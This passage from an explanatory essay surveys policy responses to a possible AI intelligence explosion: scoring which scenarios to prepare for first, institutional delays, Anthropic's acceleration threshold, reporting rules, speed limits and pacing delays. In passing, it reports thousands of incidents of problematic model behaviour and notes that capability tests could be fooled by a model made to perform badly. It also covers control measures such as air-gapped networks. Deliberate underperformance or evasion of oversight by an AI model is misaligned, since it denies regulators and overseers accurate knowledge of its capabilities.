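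The leader in AI may first need factories and experiments to turn its lead into weapons or wealth. Chan and colleagues add that AI progress could even make conflict less likely if it mainly helped defenders. The leader could also spend its three-month lead on safety work without falling behind. But a one-month pause would give up a 6.8-fold scaleup in a year of 10^10 progress, compared with 1.2-fold at today's pace, so competition would discourage testing when the first three dangers made it most valuable.

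### Defences that take years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. They expect this to force people to make one important, hard-to-reverse decision after another. Legislatures, courts and regulators would have to make many of those decisions with procedures designed for slower change.

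Some defences also depend on physical work more than the threats do. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

As a simplified example, suppose that designing a virus or a vaccine takes a year, and that trials and production of the vaccine take another year. If both sides start together, the threat arrives after 12 months and the defence after 24. If AI makes design ten times as fast but doesn't speed up trials or production, the threat arrives after about five weeks and the defence after 13 months. The period without protection is still a year, but it begins with far less warning, and an attacker could design ten viruses while the defender tests and produces one vaccine. Models with dangerous biological skills might also appear before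 developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

Digital defences have a better chance of keeping up. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up repairing weaknesses as much as finding them. But Chan and colleagues note that organisations' own procedures may still slow defenders down.

Physical work would also slow many attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulations may apply. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it surpassed people in general, which would give society more time to respond.

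These delays protect most against weapons that need large factories or repeated testing. They protect less against cyberattacks and persuasion, which need little physical work, or against a pathogen that someone has to make only once. If laboratories and supply chains limit how fast weapons can be developed, ten-billionfold growth might produce a new physical weapon hardly any sooner than thousandfold growth would.

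## Whether to plan for this case first

Governments, companies and safety researchers have limited money and attention, so they have to choose which dangers from AI to prepare for first. One proposal is to start with a scaleup of 10^3 to 10^10 within a year, because it is the most decision-relevant threat model, meaning the account of how harm could happen that should most influence what people do now.

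The most likely case isn't always the most decision-relevant one. A simple way to compare cases is to multiply three numbers:

decision-relevance = probability × stakes × effect of acting now

Probability is the chance that the case happens. Stakes are the expected loss if it happens without further preparation. The effect of acting now is the share of that loss that present work would prevent. Even a very likely disaster scores zero if present work would prevent none of the loss.

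### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this table are invented, and the losses are on an arbitrary scale. The fourth column is based on the assumption that 100 people spend a year preparing for that one case.

| Case | Probability | Expected loss | Share of the loss that the work prevents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleup of 10^3 or more in a year | 20% | 100 | 5% | 1.00 |
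| Acceleration over several years | 50% | 40 | 3% | 0.60 |
| No acceleration | 30% | 20 | 4% | 0.24 |

The one-year scaleup scores highest although it is the least likely case. It would fall behind a slower acceleration, which scores 0.60, if preparing for the one-year scaleup prevented less than 3% of the loss. At 2%, its score would be 0.40. It would also fall behind if its probability dropped below about 13.5% and the lost probability went to the slower acceleration.

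Published estimates of the probability vary widely. Davidson and Houlden's simulations put the chance of a 10^3 scaleup within a year at about 60% once AI research is fully automated, which would make this the most likely case. Few comparable estimates exist of how much preparation would help, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Planners choose between measures, and one measure can help in several cases. Suppose the same 100 people could work on something that prevents 3% of the loss in a one-year scaleup, 2% in a slower acceleration and 1% if there is no acceleration. Its total score would be 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 1.06. Work that helps only in a one-year scaleup would score slightly lower, at 1.00, even though it prevents more of the loss in that case. Thinking about one case first is a reasonable way to find good measures, but planners should compare them across all the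 cases before choosing.

### Acting before it starts

In a slow transition, people can see what goes wrong and then respond. Chan and colleagues argue that this would not work in an intelligence explosion, because progress would outpace normal policymaking and some safeguards take years to set up. They want governments to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

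Institutions can be even harder to speed up than people. American regulators met to consider emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

Rules written early may not fit the problem when it comes. A regulator might write them around large pretraining runs and then find that most progress comes from post-training. Governments can reduce this risk by starting with things that are useful however the research develops, such as trained auditors and legal powers to demand information, and settling the details of the rules later.

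The course of a fast scaleup would also depend on a handful of companies, which would decide when to let a new system do research, how large the next step should be and who checks the results. A rule that reached only those companies could make a large difference, whereas changing the course of a slow transition means influencing thousands of employers, schools and public agencies.

But those companies may have little interest in restraint. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry cannot be relied on to rein in its own excesses. He doubts that independent monitoring of AI companies would work like bank supervision, because bank regulators have serious government penalties behind them. These are good objections to voluntary restraint, but they strengthen the case for laws aimed at these few companies.

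Preparation for a fast scaleup often works in slower cases too. Auditors who can assess a new system within a week can also do it when they have a year. Preparation for slower cases is less likely to work in a fast one, since a safety method that relies on years of trial and error would fail. Still, some slow problems need separate work. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any sudden event that would trigger an emergency plan.

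### When speed may be the wrong priority

In the fastest cases, preparation may achieve very little. Suppose the 20% in the first row of the table consists of a 15% chance of a scaleup near 10^3, where preparation prevents 6% of the loss, and a 5% chance of one near 10^10, where it prevents 2%. The scores are 0.90 and 0.10, so nine tenths of the reason to plan for this case first comes from scaleups near 10^3.

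Some measures could help even in cases near 10^10 by slowing the scaleup. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new system to help build the next, a year would allow only about four generations, too few to reach 10^10 unless each brought an enormous improvement. Preventing the fastest cases this way is more promising than trying to cope with them once they are under way.

Slower cases leave more time for useful work. Over five years, researchers could test safety methods on several generations of AI systems, and legislatures could correct a bad law, so the same effort might prevent more harm than it would in a one-year scaleup. But people in a slow transition could do much of this work later, when they know more, so doing it now adds less. The exception is work that builds on itself or takes a long time, such as training experts or developing a new research field.

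Warnings about speed can also make companies and governments hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he accepts that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore also encouraging others to race to superintelligence. A government that believes a lead of a few months will be decisive has a similar reason to rush.

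But the companies were already trying to automate AI research, so keeping quiet about the danger would not stop them. The same warning can also persuade rivals to agree on limits, if they believe an uncontrolled explosion would endanger them too. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Whether governments respond to a warning by racing or by agreeing on limits probably depends on whether they think they could control the AI they would be racing to build.

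A focus on intelligence explosions could also draw attention away from misuse and from failures that are already happening. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. These problems need attention whether or not progress accelerates.

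Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for safeguards that work at any level of capability. In Luuk's account, a superintelligent system could cause a fast catastrophe only if it had the necessary knowledge or acquired it quickly, quickly used that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and then misused that control. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent the fast catastrophe. Luuk would restrict what AI systems can do and which secrets they can read, and rely less on limiting how intelligent they are.

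Luuk supports this with a model in which an AI system searches for useful ideas by testing them. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

β + (1−β)r

A system with a β of 0.9 finds useful ideas at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, however rare those ideas are. In simulations of a digital setting, the stronger system finished 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps also needed slow outside authorisation. The stronger system wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for authorisation took up a much larger share of its total time.

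The ninefold ceiling is largely built into the model, in which β cannot exceed 1 and greater intelligence never makes a test quicker. Luuk also accepts that these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The model is therefore weak evidence against a fast scaleup, but it is a good reason to restrict access to laboratories, weapons and critical computer systems. Like the broader measure in the invented example, these restrictions would help whether progress is slow or fast.

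### Many challenges at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the world should prepare for very fast change, but they think it should prepare for more than one threat. They criticise the "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and AI solves every other problem.

They describe many other "grand challenges" that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended. A few people could use AI to seize power. New weapons could appear, including swarms of drones and engineered diseases. Societies would have to decide whether digital beings have rights and who may claim resources in space. AI could also make it easier or harder for people to work out what is true.

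The argument in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" doesn't require a scaleup of 10^3 in one year. The paper estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. If that continues until AI rivals humanity's research effort, the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Most of the challenges it describes would therefore arise in the slower cases too.

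Aligned superintelligence could handle some of these challenges better than people can, so it may make sense to leave those until it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons to work on others sooner. Some challenges will arrive before such AI does. Some opportunities will disappear early, since rivals may be more willing to share power while none of them knows who will win. People can also influence how soon trustworthy AI advice becomes available and who gets to use it.

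They propose several things to do now. Democratic countries could spread data centres and the chip supply chain among themselves so that no one group controls them all. Developers could build AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions. Governments could remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, and start designing institutions for digital beings and space.

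Asking which challenges can wait makes a list this long easier to prioritize, and it also helps with planning for a one-year scaleup. A treaty or a new inspection agency takes years to establish, so that work should start early. People could leave many technical questions to better AI systems, provided they can trust the answers.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put much more weight on what happens outside AI companies. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

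Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between new capabilities and real effects. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities down. Others see the obstacles clearly but mainly want to protect existing jobs and rules. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

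Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic about the obstacle, but think the sceptic should go on to ask how trials could become faster while remaining safe, for example by doing more of the testing on computers.

They want many kinds of defence against AI risks and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. Resilience is useful at any speed of AI progress, which gives it an advantage over measures that help only in an explosion.

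Kapoor and colleagues consider it possible that AI will automate AI research. They want to test this with long, open-ended research tasks, because most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If AI remains weak at such work, a one-year scaleup becomes less likely and its score in the ranking falls.

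Slow institutions would probably reduce the harm from a scaleup more than they would slow the scaleup. An AI company can change its training code without a clinical trial, and attackers don't wait for a regulator's approval. Resilience also takes years to build, so someone who expects an explosion soon has even more reason to start now. The two approaches compete for money and attention, but they conflict less than they seem to.

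### Anthropic's threshold

Some planning already treats acceleration as a danger in its own right. Anthropic (2026) has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that it introduced in 2023 and last revised in July 2026. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and according to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research
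- the cause is plausibly AI automating research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs

A doubled pace is still below the claimed range, so the threshold gives some warning. The warning could be short, though, because progress at only three times the old pace would reach 10^3 in a year.

Cotra concluded on 6 November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, after METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it changed its prospectus, the document describing its share offering, to say that the company had met it. Both statements can be true because the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading rather than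 about a single model. Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

Including expected progress in the threshold makes it much more useful. METR's comparison relied on about a year of recent scores, and if a company waited that long for evidence, a one-year scaleup could already be over. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. An outside body with access to the company's records would make the warning more reliable.

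### Reporting rules and speed limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to get that access. They note that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors on three subjects:

- how likely an explosion is, including how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers
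- whether one has begun, including how much research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving
- how well people oversee the research, including who approves wider internal use of a new system and what incidents have occurred

The spending figures would help researchers estimate r. Chan and colleagues also suggest having independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or having auditors work inside some companies. They cite American nuclear and banking regulators as models. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or exceed some level of ability.

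Information alone would not slow an explosion. Governments could also make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Chan and colleagues call the second option a speed limit in a summary of their proposals. For example, if a company could double its effective compute at most once every three months, it could gain at most 16-fold in a year, somewhat more than the recent tenfold and far below 10^3.

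A limit like this would do little harm if progress never accelerated, because companies would rarely reach it. But it would be hard to enforce, since nobody can measure large gains in effective compute directly. Regulators would probably have to use capability tests, and a company could hide progress by withholding its best model or making it perform badly.

Other proposals are meant for cases where rules fail. Governments could work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research projects, and require companies to run some AI research on networks with no outside connection. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents, prepare ways to verify agreements and practise their responses in war games. They could also make emergency plans for a loss of control over AI or mass unemployment, and fund medical defences against engineered diseases.

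Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse powers to control the pace of research. A badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Slowing research would also delay medical and other benefits. These risks are a reason to give courts, auditors or legislatures a check on these powers before an emergency, when officials would have less time to debate how the check should work.

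### Six weeks or three days

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would begin as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

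Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

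The AI Futures Project valued the same delay at a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up in a close commercial race, whereas the model estimates how much time the world gains. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep finding improvements to use when training starts.

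Neither number measures the benefit of better security and alignment, which were the purpose of the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Still, the low estimate is a reason not to judge a pause by its length alone.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. If Anthropic repeated this wait for every generation throughout an explosion, it would gain more time than it would from the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed 60- to 90-day wait would gain about two months, but this generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

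A single company's restraint also does little if its competitors keep going. After an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group ultimately wants an international agreement.

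Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a complete pause would be infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project expects that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would support resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Diplomacy should come before company waiting periods if safety work needs many years, but those waiting periods could matter a great deal if a few extra months are enough.
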